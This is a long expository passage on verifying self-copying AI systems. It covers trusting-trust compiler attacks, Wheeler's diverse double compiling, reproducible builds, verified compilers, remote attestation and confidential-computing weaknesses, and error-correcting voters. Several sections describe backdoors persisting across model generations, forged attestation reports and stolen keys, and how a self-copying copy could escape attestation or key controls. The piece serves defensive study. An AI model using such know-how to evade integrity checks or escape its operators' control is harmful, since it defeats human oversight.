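Wheeler argues that this result doesn't undermine his method. Knight and Leveson's programs had to agree on every permitted input, whereas his compilers have to handle only the source code under test. He adds that a change that reinserts itself takes deliberate, clever programming, so two groups of developers are very unlikely to produce the same one by accident. He accepts that both compilers could make the same ordinary mistake on that source code, which the comparison would not detect. His argument is convincing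 for compilers but carries over less well to a checker that has to catch many kinds of faults in many different payloads, because that task is closer to the one Knight and Leveson studied.

Wheeler recommends a second compiler that shares no ancestry with the suspect, ideally one that no version of the suspect has compiled. An old compiler can help, since whoever made it decades ago is unlikely to have aimed a hidden change at a suspect that did not yet exist. The tester needs a genuine old copy, preferably on its original disc. Running the test on a different operating system and processor also guards against hidden changes in the original ones. An earlier version of the suspect can serve as the second compiler, but Wheeler considers this weaker evidence because both versions may descend from the same corrupted ancestor. The same objection applies to using one copy of a self-copying AI system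 to check another, since the two will agree if both have inherited a checker that accepts everything.

### Reproducible builds and very small starting programs

For a long time, compiling the same source code twice often gave different files, because a build might record the time, a folder name or the order in which the computer read the files. A reproducible build avoids such differences. heise online's *Debian 14* describes reproducible packages as bit-identical when the source code and build conditions are the same. Lamb (2025), in *Free software activities in October 2025*, explains that this allows several outside parties to rebuild a program and agree on whether someone has compromised it.

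Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, announced in May 2026 that it must ship reproducible packages (*bits from the release team*, 2026). Its software now keeps new packages out of "testing", the collection that will become the next version, if nobody can reproduce them. It also holds back updates that make existing packages less reproducible.

The Reproducible Builds project, which coordinates much of this work, runs a server that monitors Debian's official packages and tries to rebuild them (Reproducible Builds, 2026). Other distributions are developing similar checks. openSUSE's build service can now verify reproducibility, and Julien Malka and Arnout Engelen have designed a decentralised way to monitor it in NixOS, according to a later report from the project (Reproducible Builds, 2026). The work continues, and in July 2026 alone Lamb (2026) submitted more than 11 patches for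 packages with reproducibility problems.

Reproducible builds provide the determinism that Wheeler's comparison needs, but they do not by themselves expose the kind of change Thompson described. If everyone rebuilds a program with the same altered compiler, everyone gets the same altered program, so comparing the results does not reveal the change.

Bootstrapping from a very small program avoids the inherited compiler. Developers start with a program short enough for a person to inspect byte by byte, use it to build a slightly more capable tool, and repeat this until they have a modern compiler. The live-bootstrap project, which Reproducible Builds (2025) lists among the topics at the WHY2025 hacker camp, works this way. In 2023 the GNU Guix developers announced that they could build the packages of Guix, another Linux distribution, from a starting program of 357 bytes.

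The Guix build still relied on much larger programs, including the Linux kernel. Someone also has to read the source code of every stage, which is far longer than the 357-byte starting binary. A compiler bootstrapped from that binary can serve as the second compiler in Wheeler's diverse double-compiling test.

### Models that help build their successors

A model that helps build the next model is like a compiler that compiles its own next version. The forum post *Is a self iterating AGI vulnerable to Thompson style trojans* compares training data and network architecture to source code, and the trained model to machine code. It asks whether a hidden change could persist from one model to the next, and what bootstrapping would mean for a neural network.

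Researchers have since tested parts of the comparison. In 2022, a group at Cambridge showed that a compiler can insert a hidden change into a machine-learning model, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust*. The group concluded that people need to establish the origin of everything that goes into a model, including the software tools and the order of the training data. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) studied coding agents that write their own next versions. They found that a harmful change in these agents is less reliable than Thompson's, but often persists in later versions. The agents rewrote their scaffolds and prompts but not their weights, so the result does not show that a trained model would pass a hidden change to a newly trained successor.

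Such a change could be harder to find in weights than in code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that security tools can flag a modified line of code, whereas a change made through training data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace. Another forum post, *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, uses Thompson's argument to support studying models' internal workings directly. That would be like reading machine code, which is already hard even though engineers designed every instruction in it.

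### Why training does not fit Wheeler's method

Training usually violates the assumption of determinism. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the sum. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each addition is rounded back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. Chips that train models add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. Each update to the weights starts from the result of the previous one, so tiny differences can grow until two runs end with different weights throughout.

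Developers can reduce the variation by fixing the order of operations and the random choices, though this is usually slower. With the same hardware and software, they can sometimes repeat a training run exactly. But Wheeler's method needs a second, different tool. Two good compilers produce programs that behave alike because the rules of the programming language determine what a compiled program should do, but no such rules determine what a network should do after training on a given set of data. Two equally good training programs can therefore produce models that answer differently, and comparing their bits would lead a checker to reject both.

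The difficulty is greater when the old model writes some of the training data or code for the new one, because the old model is then in effect part of the compiler. An independently made model given the same job would write different data or code, so the successor would be different even if neither model had a hidden fault.

If someone did obtain an exact match, it would show only that the weights came from the stated data and code. In Wheeler's method, a person then reads the source code to see whether it is harmful, but the training data for a large model is far too long for anyone to read. Even a complete reading might not reveal what the model would learn from it.

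Comparing hashes is still enough to check an exact copy of finished weights. The program that compares the hashes, the inference software and the scaffold code are ordinary programs, so people can use Wheeler's method on the compilers that build them if the source code is available and the builds are deterministic.

### Verified compilers and the trust in their proofs

Another way to rule out a hidden change is to prove mathematically that a compiler is correct. A verified compiler comes with a proof that whenever it accepts a source program, the machine code it produces behaves as that program specifies. A proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, checks each step. Compilers suit this approach because it is fairly clear what a correct one should do.

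The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with large numbers of random programs. They found errors in every compiler they tested, but in CompCert they found them only in parts that the proof did not cover. This is good evidence that such proofs prevent real faults.

Thompson's change persists because each compiler passes it on to the next, and a verified compiler can pass on its correctness in the same way. If a correct compiler compiles its own source code, the result behaves as that source code specifies, so it is correct too, and so is every later generation made this way. CakeML, a verified compiler for a version of the ML language, can compile itself, but CompCert cannot, because it compiles C and its developers wrote it mostly in the language of a proof assistant.

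A proof about source code alone would not be enough, since an altered compiler could translate correct source code into another altered compiler. Wheeler cites Wolfgang Goerigk's argument that the proof must extend to the machine code, and in 2005 he considered such a proof difficult even for simple languages. CakeML's developers have since produced one by compiling inside a proof assistant and proving the result correct.

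A proof covers only the properties stated in it. A compiler proved to preserve a program's answers might still change the program's running time, which can reveal a secret. The proof also applies only to one exact sequence of bits. If an error changes a bit in a copy of a verified checker, the proof no longer applies to that copy, and someone needs another way to detect the change.

A more basic objection is that the proof assistant is also a program, so it could have a fault that lets it accept a false proof, or an altered compiler could have built it. Developers respond by keeping the part that accepts or rejects each proof step very small. In the proof assistant HOL Light, this part is about 400 lines long, short enough for a specialist to read in full. Developers can also check the same proof with a separately written program. For his own proofs, Wheeler used Prover9, which searches for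 proofs automatically, and Ivy, a separate program that checks them.

These measures reduce how much people have to take on trust, but these programs all still run on a processor. Thompson warned that a hidden change is harder to detect at lower levels of the machine, and that one in a processor's microcode, the built-in instructions that control its operation, would be almost impossible to find.

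## Trusted hardware and remote attestation

Trusted hardware builds on the idea Cohen raised in 1985, that one very small incorruptible part could make a system's other checks reliable. A manufacturer builds into a chip either a secret key that software can use but not read, or a short program that runs first and that software cannot change. A self-copying AI system can copy its weights, its scaffold and any checker it stores as a file, but not a key that exists only in the circuits of one chip.

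The chip, or the program fixed in it, then serves as the root of trust. The machine produces no evidence about this component, so someone else has to vouch for it, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334). The document also defines common terms for checking a distant machine. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published it as an informational document, not a standard.

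### Secure boot and measured boot

When a computer starts, a small built-in program loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel loads everything else. In secure boot, each stage verifies the next one's signature before running it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes servers that hold certificates from operating system makers and halt startup if the bootloader has no valid signature. NVIDIA's GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in large AI models, likewise run only firmware (built-in software) that NVIDIA has signed.

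Measured boot keeps a record and lets the machine continue. Each stage hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash, called a measurement, to a protected register. Many computers keep such registers in a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip with its own keys. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. It can only add a measurement, and the chip then computes

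new value = hash(old value followed by the new measurement)

To illustrate with a simpler formula, suppose the register starts at 0 and the chip updates it by multiplying the old value by 7, adding the measurement, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 101.

| Program about to run | Its measurement | Calculation | New register value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 20 | 7 × 0 + 20 = 20 | 20 |
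| Kernel | 33 | 7 × 20 + 33 = 173 | 72 |
| Checker | 11 | 7 × 72 + 11 = 515 | 10 |

The final value depends on every program and their order. An altered kernel with a measurement of 34 would make the register end at 17. That kernel could still get the register to 10 by giving a false measurement of 4 for the checker, but only because this formula, unlike a real hash, is easy to work backwards.

An altered program can misreport what it loads next, but it cannot remove its own measurement, because the previous stage recorded it before the program ran. Nothing inside the copied package could expose a checker that accepts everything, but the fault shows up in the register if a sound earlier stage measures the checker. The first stage has no such protection. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM doesn't collect measurements itself and depends on another component to supply them, so that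 component has to be sound.

### How a distant machine proves what it loaded

A register value is of little use if only the machine itself can read it. In remote attestation, the machine sends signed evidence of what it has loaded to someone elsewhere. RFC 9334 distinguishes three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier is the checker that assesses it, and the relying party uses the verifier's answer to decide what the machine may do. A simple exchange goes as follows:

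1. The verifier sends the attester a nonce, a number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The attester's chip signs the register value together with the nonce.
3. The verifier checks the signature with the chip's public key, for which the manufacturer has issued a certificate.
4. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and compares the register value with its reference value, 10 in the example.
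5. The relying party receives the result and makes its decision.

Without the nonce, a machine could save a good report, load something else and send the old report again. But the nonce proves only that the chip signed the report recently. The measurements in the report may date from the last time the machine started, perhaps months earlier.

Remote attestation can be used to decide whether to release a key. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that wants to protect a machine-learning model inside devices it has sold. The device stores the weights encrypted, and the manufacturer's server sends the decryption key only after a successful attestation. The manufacturer holds the reference value and makes the comparison on its own side, so a fault in the copied package cannot affect either.

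### What happens when the system moves

When a system copies itself to another machine, the hardware key stays on the original machine. The copy can request a report from the new machine's chip, but that chip signs with its own key. If the new machine has no such chip, it cannot produce a report. The table shows how this affects a system with encrypted weights.

| Situation | What the verifier receives | Does the relying party release the key? |
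|---|---|---|
| Sound system on the original machine | a valid report with the value 10 | yes |
| Altered checker on the original machine | a valid report with another value | no |
| Saved report from an earlier day | a valid signature with the wrong nonce | no |
| Sound copy on a machine with its own trusted chip | a valid report from a different chip | only if it accepts that chip |
| Sound copy on an ordinary machine | nothing | no |

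The fourth case depends on what the verifier has to establish. A verifier that accepts any genuine chip from a given manufacturer will treat a copy on a stranger's server the same as one on its owner's server. Birkholz and colleagues note that a company may not want every healthy laptop of the same make on its network, only the ones it owns. The company can limit trust to its own machines by listing their keys. With such a list, a copy of a self-copying system could get its own key only on a listed machine.

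In what RFC 9334 calls the passport model, the attester keeps the verifier's signed result and presents it to relying parties itself. The stored result is an ordinary file, so a copy of the attester could present an old approval issued to the original. To prevent this, the result has to expire quickly or work only with a key that stays in the chip.

Encryption also stops protecting the weights once they are in use. A model cannot ordinarily run on encrypted weights, so the machine must hold them in readable form. Software that can read the decrypted weights can also send them elsewhere, and a copy made from them will not need the key.

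### Confidential computing

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, isolates a running program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Confidential computing uses enclaves to protect data while a program uses it, whereas ordinary encryption protects data only in storage or crossing a network. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others.

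*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that a cloud company runs the chip, its manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. In principle, the customer can then run a checker on a machine whose owner might want to alter the checker.

Confidential computing protects a virtual machine from outsiders. Nertney and Mandakolathur list as goals preventing the host (the software with which the owner runs the physical machine) from reading or altering what is in the virtual machine. An AI agent inside the virtual machine is protected too. Confidential computing will not prevent the agent from sending out its weights if the agent's software allows it to send files, and it hides what the agent is doing from the machine's owner.

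### What AI hardware attests to

NVIDIA introduced the first commercial confidential mode for GPUs with the H100. By September 2025, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered H100s in this mode, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The GPU depends on a confidential virtual machine running on an Intel or AMD processor, so a verifier needs evidence about both chips.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructs the H100's side of the attestation process. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the GPU. The GPU combines this secret key with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs attestation reports. The verifier, which runs in the confidential virtual machine, follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate and checks with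 an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It uses its own stored copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

The GPU's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for that version of the driver and firmware and compares them with the records. Programs can use the GPU only after attestation succeeds, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

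The GPU and processor attestation reports do not directly identify the model. The GPU's report covers its own firmware and settings, and the processor's covers the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. If that software later reads weights from a disk, the reports cover the weights only indirectly, through whatever check the software makes. Verifying a self-copying system's whole payload therefore also requires a hash or signature check on the weights, and confirmation that the measured software performs it.

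Attestation that compares measurements with exact reference values can also reject sound hardware. NVIDIA repairs some H100-generation GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the change as legitimate, so working GPUs failed attestation. NVIDIA told customers to install a newer driver and to explain to their security teams that nobody had broken in.

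Attestation has more parts to cover in systems with several GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested NVIDIA's newer B300 for Phala, a company that sells confidential computing. A customer could verify the processor's evidence and the GPUs' confidential mode. But the cloud company ran the switches that connect the GPUs, and the customer could get no attested evidence about the program managing those switches or the routes it had set. NVIDIA says that the confidential mode of its Vera Rubin system covers the full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors.

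The published accounts also differ on whether these chips encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the H100 leaves its high-speed memory and its direct links to other GPUs unencrypted, and that the later B100 encrypts both. Yin and Wang describe the memory of the even newer B300 as blocked from outside access but not encrypted.

NVIDIA keeps most of its design secret, which limits what outsiders can confirm. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypted most bulk data and commands between processor and GPU but left some coordinating signals exposed. A malicious host might in some cases be able to use these signals to interfere with operations, which the researchers call a partial loss of integrity. They could not assess the main software through which programs use the GPU because NVIDIA does not publish the source code. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

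Intel has allowed closer inspection of TDX. Its researchers and Google's cloud security team spent five months reviewing it together in 2025, and Intel then patched five vulnerabilities, according to Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration*. The review shows that outside experts can find faults in this hardware and that Intel fixes them, but customers were relying on the attestation while those faults were present.

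How much trusted hardware slows a model depends on the set-up. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of about 1 to 3% when running well-configured models on B200 GPUs, and 10 to 13% when training on eight of them. Standard software without their adjustments lost 30 to 40%. On the B300, Yin and Wang measured losses of 13 to 27%, much of which they recovered by changing how the software schedules its work. All four researchers work for companies in this business, and Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection holds. Still, their figures suggest that speed alone is no longer a strong reason to run a model without attestation.

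### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Attestation assumes that the signing key cannot leave the chip. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that breaks this assumption on current servers. According to SecurityWeek, someone with physical access to a machine can extract keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys that attackers can use to undermine NVIDIA's confidential mode as well. The attacker could then run AI workloads without any of the protections. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level.

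Someone who extracts an attestation key can copy it between machines like any other file. A self-copying system that carried the key could produce a valid report for any software, even on hardware with no protection. The manufacturer can revoke the key, but only after learning that someone has stolen it.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, acknowledges the research but maintains the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. According to the forum post, AMD takes the same position, and Intel cannot repair the memory encryption by updating the processor's built-in instructions. By contrast, NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper lists protection against "basic physical attacks" on memory connections as a goal. But NVIDIA's GPUs rely on the Intel or AMD processor beside them to protect the main memory, so the goal depends on protection that neither company promises.

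Newer attacks give more reason to doubt trusted hardware. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that after one brief visit to a server, an attacker could run their own software on Intel TDX and have it pass attestation as someone else's trusted workload. The researchers also interfered with protected virtual machines on AMD processors. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported two attacks that expose data in virtual machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP. One of them, Mior, also lets an attacker change memory and forge attestation reports.

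The manufacturers can reply that few people have physical access to a server in a guarded data centre. De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that technicians, suppliers and authorities with legal powers can all get access, and that companies use confidential computing to protect data from the cloud provider itself. Their answer is persuasive when the machine's owner is the suspected party, but less so for a company that attests servers on its own premises and worries mainly about altered software. Copied software cannot physically tamper with a server, but it may end up on a machine whose owner can open the case.

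A verifier can also receive genuine evidence about the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a study, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, of the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The study found that a client could verify a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. If a relying party releases a key to encrypted weights over such a connection, the key could go to a machine that never passed the check.

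### What a genuine report does not cover

Even with sound hardware, a matching attestation report proves only that the machine loaded the expected software. Like a valid signature, it does not show that the software is safe.

The report also describes a past state of the machine. Birkholz and colleagues accept that the attester's state may change immediately after it produces the evidence, and that a verifier can only choose how old a report may be. An agent can start from exactly the expected files, then write notes, download tools and change its scaffold while it runs. Measurements taken at startup will not reveal these changes, and requesting another report helps only if the machine takes new measurements.

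Attestation replaces trust in the machine's owner with trust in the manufacturer. Anyone who can interfere with the manufacturing process and obtain the keys can forge evidence. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a factory that encrypts these keys needs further keys to do so, and someone has to protect those too. In practice, locked doors and limited access protect the last keys. Thompson's warning about hidden changes in a processor also applies, because the verifier can't inspect the circuits that produce the report.

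The manufacturer may supply the checker too. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* evaluated confidential H100 machines on Google Cloud using open-source tools, Intel's Trust Authority and NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. Intel and NVIDIA each use their own service to assess evidence from their own hardware. A customer who relies on such a service trusts one company for the key, the reference values and the verdict. Separate verifiers are possible, but they still have to start from the manufacturer's certificate.

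A copy on ordinary hardware produces no attestation report, which matters only if someone requires one. Under RFC 9334, the relying party assumes by default that a machine does not comply, so a missing report counts as failure. A bank's server might refuse to deal with such a machine. But a model with openly published weights needs no key, and an agent that already has a computer and an internet connection may need nothing from a relying party. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, nobody required attestation from the machines.

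Birkholz and colleagues describe a case in which the device itself requires attestation. A watchdog timer in a protected part of the machine, such as a TPM, forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. This is meant to free devices from malicious software that blocks updates. The timer works only on machines whose makers have installed it. If a system copies itself to a machine without one, the copy is not subject to the forced restarts, and it does not have the original machine's key.

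### Attestation without special hardware

Researchers developed software-only attestation schemes, such as SWATT and Pioneer, for the many cheap devices that have no trusted chip. These schemes rely on how long a device takes to answer. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, and the device computes a checksum of its own memory, reading it in an unpredictable order that depends on the challenge. The verifier then compares the checksum and the response time with those expected from an unaltered device. An altered device would have to do extra work to hide its changes during the calculation, which should delay its answer.

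Suppose an unaltered device takes 100 milliseconds to make a million reads, at 100 nanoseconds each. If hiding a change adds 10 nanoseconds to each read, the altered device needs 110 milliseconds. Over a short cable, the verifier can easily measure the 10-millisecond difference. Over the internet, delays can vary by more than that from one message to the next, so the verifier might reject an unaltered device or accept an altered one.

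*ASSURED* (2018) makes this objection, concluding that the timing assumptions hold only when the verifier and the device are directly connected. It adds that the method needs a checksum program that nobody can make faster or smaller. If someone finds a quicker version, an altered device can use the time saved to hide the change. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) calls SWATT and Pioneer largely heuristic because they don't prove how much extra work an attacker could hide. It proposes its own software root of trust.

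The most important objection for self-copying systems is that an altered device can get outside help. According to *Attestation Waves* (2021), it can pass the challenge to another device, which computes the right answer in time. The review *Remote Attestation* (2021) lists among the method's assumptions that the attacker cannot cooperate with other devices or run parts of the calculation in parallel. A system that spreads by copying itself to other computers is likely to have such devices available. A sound copy on a faster machine could answer for an altered one, and because no hardware key is involved, the verifier could not tell from the answer which machine computed it.

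The method remains useful where the verifier controls the connection. *Remote Attestation* notes that engineers have adopted it on several embedded systems, the small computers inside other products, and that it needs no change to the device. Gu and colleagues cite SAGE, a 2023 system that runs a software check on a GPU from an enclave on the same computer's processor. The enclave and the GPU are close enough for timing to be informative, but the enclave is itself trusted hardware.

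## Error-correcting codes and correctors that make mistakes

A hash, a signature or an attestation report can reveal damage in a copy but cannot repair it. The recipient has to fetch the file again from an undamaged source, and a self-copying AI system may have no such source left. An error-correcting code stores extra bits with the data, which a corrector (a program or circuit) uses to find and fix a limited number of errors. The corrector can also make mistakes, and mathematicians have worked out how much it can still repair when it does.

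### How a code finds an error

The simplest code repeats each bit. With two copies of a bit, one error can turn 00 into 01. The corrector can detect the error because the copies differ, but it cannot determine whether the original was 00 or 11. With three copies, 010 is closer to 000 than to 111, so the corrector can restore 000.

The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. It is named after Richard Hamming, who introduced his codes in 1950. The strings that a code allows are its codewords, and the code's distance, *d*, is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of them. Up to *d* − 1 errors cannot turn one codeword into another, so the code can detect them. The code can correct errors if the damaged string is still closer to the original codeword than to any other. This holds for up to (*d* − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, so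 a code with distance 3 can correct one error and a code with distance 5 can correct two.

One of Hamming's codes adds three check bits to every four bits of data and has distance 3. The data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. The encoder chooses each check bit so that a certain group of positions contains an even number of 1s. The data 1011 become 0110011. If copying flips the bit in position 6, the result is 0110001.

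| Group | Positions in the group | Bits received | Number of 1s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | pass |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | fail |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | fail |

The numbers of the failed groups, 2 and 4, add up to 6, which is the position of the error. This works because only position 6 belongs to groups 2 and 4 but not to group 1.

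If copying flips positions 6 and 7 together, the result is 0110000. Only group 1 fails, so the corrector flips position 1 and produces 1110000. This is a valid codeword, so it passes all the checks, but it stands for the data 1000 and has three wrong bits instead of two. Adding an eighth bit that makes the total number of 1s even raises the distance to 4. The corrector can then detect two flips and report that it cannot repair them.

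Computer memory commonly uses codes of this last kind (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026, *RangeGuard*). But errors in memory chips often come in clusters, because one faulty part can affect many neighbouring bits. Reed–Solomon codes handle clusters better by treating several bits as one symbol. They need two check symbols for each wrong symbol they correct, however many of its bits are wrong. GPU memory typically has 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data, an overhead of 6.25%, compared with 200% for storing everything three times.

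### Three copies and a vote

Tripling is still the easiest scheme to analyse. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights has 1.12 trillion bits. If each bit has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being copied wrongly, a copy has about one wrong bit on average.

Suppose someone makes three copies independently, and a program takes the majority value at each bit. The result is wrong only where at least two copies have an error at the same bit. There are three pairs of copies, and the probability that both copies in a pair are wrong at a given bit is 10⁻¹² × 10⁻¹², so the probability of error for each bit is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. Over the whole model, the expected number of wrong bits falls from about one to about 3 × 10⁻¹².

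Almost all of that improvement depends on the copies' errors being independent. Voting among the children of one parent can remove errors made in the latest round of copying, but not errors already in the parent's file, because all three copies inherit them. A small shared cause also matters here, as it does for a pair of checkers. If one error in a thousand comes from a faulty component that handles all three copies, the vote leaves about 0.001 wrong bits on average instead of 3 trillionths.

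*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay about self-replicating spacecraft, describes how engineers guarded against shared faults in the Space Shuttle's computers. Four identical machines voted on their results, which dealt with hardware failures. A fifth ran separately developed software, because a programming mistake in the other four would have affected all of them.

### When the voter can fail

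The discussion so far has assumed that the program that counts the votes makes no mistakes. John von Neumann dropped this assumption in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He considered a component that takes the majority of three inputs but gives the opposite answer with probability *e*.

Suppose each input is wrong with probability *x*, independently of the others. The probability that exactly two are wrong is 3*x*²(1 − *x*), and the probability that all three are wrong is *x*³. Together these make 3*x*² − 2*x*³, the probability that the majority is wrong. The output is then wrong in either of two cases: the majority is wrong and the voter works, or the majority is right and the voter fails. Adding the two probabilities gives

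new error = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³)

The outputs of three such voters can serve as the inputs to another, and so on. The table shows the error rate after each successive vote, starting with inputs that are wrong 10% of the time.

| Votes so far | Error if *e* = 0.01 | Error if *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| 1 | 0.0374 | 0.2168 |
| 2 | 0.0140 | 0.2724 |
| 3 | 0.0106 | 0.3093 |
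| 4 | 0.0103 | 0.3367 |
| In the long run | 0.0103 | 0.5000 |

With *e* = 0.01, voting removes most of the original error, but the rate settles near 0.0103. Even if all three inputs are right, the voter is wrong 1% of the time, and nothing corrects the last voter's mistakes. The remaining 0.0003 comes from the rare cases when two inputs are wrong. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* states that repeated voting drives the error towards zero, but in von Neumann's formula this happens only if the voter never fails.

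With *e* = 0.2, voting increases the error towards 0.5, at which point the output contains no information about the original.

A three-way vote can reduce the error rate only if the voter's own probability of failure, *e*, is below 1/6. The margin is how far the error rate is below 50%. If 49% of the inputs are wrong, the margin is one percentage point. A perfect vote reduces the error to 48.5%, which widens the margin to 1.5 points, and no three-way vote can widen a margin by a larger factor. A voter that fails with probability *e* then multiplies the margin by 1 − 2*e*. The margin can therefore grow only if 1.5 × (1 − 2*e*) is greater than 1, which means that *e* must be below 1/6.

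This is an error threshold, a rate above which a correcting process can no longer preserve its information. Manfred Eigen later found a different threshold for copying under natural selection. A vote with more inputs can tolerate a less reliable voter. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) derives a general formula that puts the limit on the voter's error rate at about 23% for five inputs and closer to 50% as the number of inputs grows. But the output still cannot be more reliable than the voter that produces it.

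The one-in-six limit applies only where all three inputs should carry the same signal. In a computation, a component often combines different signals, which cannot be used to check one another. Von Neumann's proof for whole networks required *e* to be below 0.0073, though he did not regard this figure as final. His method was also impractical, because the number of components roughly tripled with each successive step of the computation. For 160 steps he calculated about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, somewhat more than the estimated number of electrons in the universe.

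### Bundles of wires

Von Neumann's second method avoids the enormous amount of hardware that the first requires and the dependence on a last voter. It replaces every wire with a bundle of thousands of wires that should all carry the same signal. In the version he analysed, a bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.

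Each step of the computation goes through two stages. In the first, a large set of components does the actual work on the bundles, which tends to increase the proportion of wrong wires. In the second, a "restoring organ" brings that proportion back down. When he built one from three-way voters, it worked like this:

1. Each wire in the bundle splits into three.
2. A fixed but irregular rearrangement mixes up all the resulting wires, so that copies of the same wire go to different voters.
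3. Each voter takes three wires and puts out their majority.

If 21% of the wires are wrong and the voters work, about 12% will be wrong after the vote. Voters that fail add some errors, but the next restoring organ can remove most of these. For components that fail once in 200 operations, von Neumann estimated the chance of a malfunction at about 3% per operation with 1,000 wires in a bundle, and at less than one in a billion with 10,000. If components fail more often than about 1.07% of the time, no bundle is large enough to make the system reliable.

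The result can be more reliable than any single component because the whole bundle carries the answer. If one component had to read the bundle and give a single "yes" or "no", that component's error rate would again limit the reliability of the result. A checker that returns "accept" or "reject" to an ordinary program has such a component as its last step.

The rearrangement of the wires matters because of feedback. Von Neumann gives the example of a small memory circuit meant to fire on every other time step. If it misses once, it continues on the wrong beat until it makes another mistake. In a bundle of such circuits without mixing, one circuit after another would go wrong, with nothing to correct them. Mixing lets each circuit keep receiving signals from others, most of which are still right.

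Von Neumann called unrealistic his own assumption that every component fails with the same fixed probability, whatever its inputs and history. He considered bundles of around 20,000 wires impractical with the technology of his day. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed 14,000 times as many to run for eight hours between errors.

### Repair without a protected corrector

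A restoring organ is a separate component with a specific place in the design. Andrei Toom, a Russian mathematician, found a way to preserve information without one, using a grid in which every cell follows the same rule and any cell can fail at any time. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023) describes this work.

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state in steps, with every cell following the same rule to set its next state from the present states of a few nearby cells. Suppose the grid stores a single bit by setting every cell to 0 or every cell to 1, and each cell has a small chance of taking the wrong state at each step. Islands of wrong cells will eventually form, and the rule has to remove them faster than they grow.

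The obvious rule, in which each cell takes the majority value of itself and its four neighbours, fails to remove even a two-by-two square of 1s among 0s. Each cell in the square is a 1 and has two neighbours that are 1s, which makes three of the five values. Random errors can slowly wear away a block of 1s. But if errors produce 1s even slightly more often than 0s, a large enough block will grow until it covers the grid.

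Toom's rule takes the majority of only three cells: the cell itself and its neighbours to the north and east. The table shows how the same square, surrounded by 0s, changes under this rule.

| Row | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 1 | 1 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| South | 1 1 | 1 1 | 1 0 | 0 0 |

The north-east corner has 0s to its north and east, so it changes to 0. The two cells next to it then change for the same reason, and the island disappears in three steps. Larger islands shrink from the same side at a steady speed, and a low rate of errors only slows this down, even if all the errors favour 1s. Simulations suggest that the rule works at error rates up to about 6%. Toom proved that it works for some positive error rate, but the known proofs guarantee only much lower rates.

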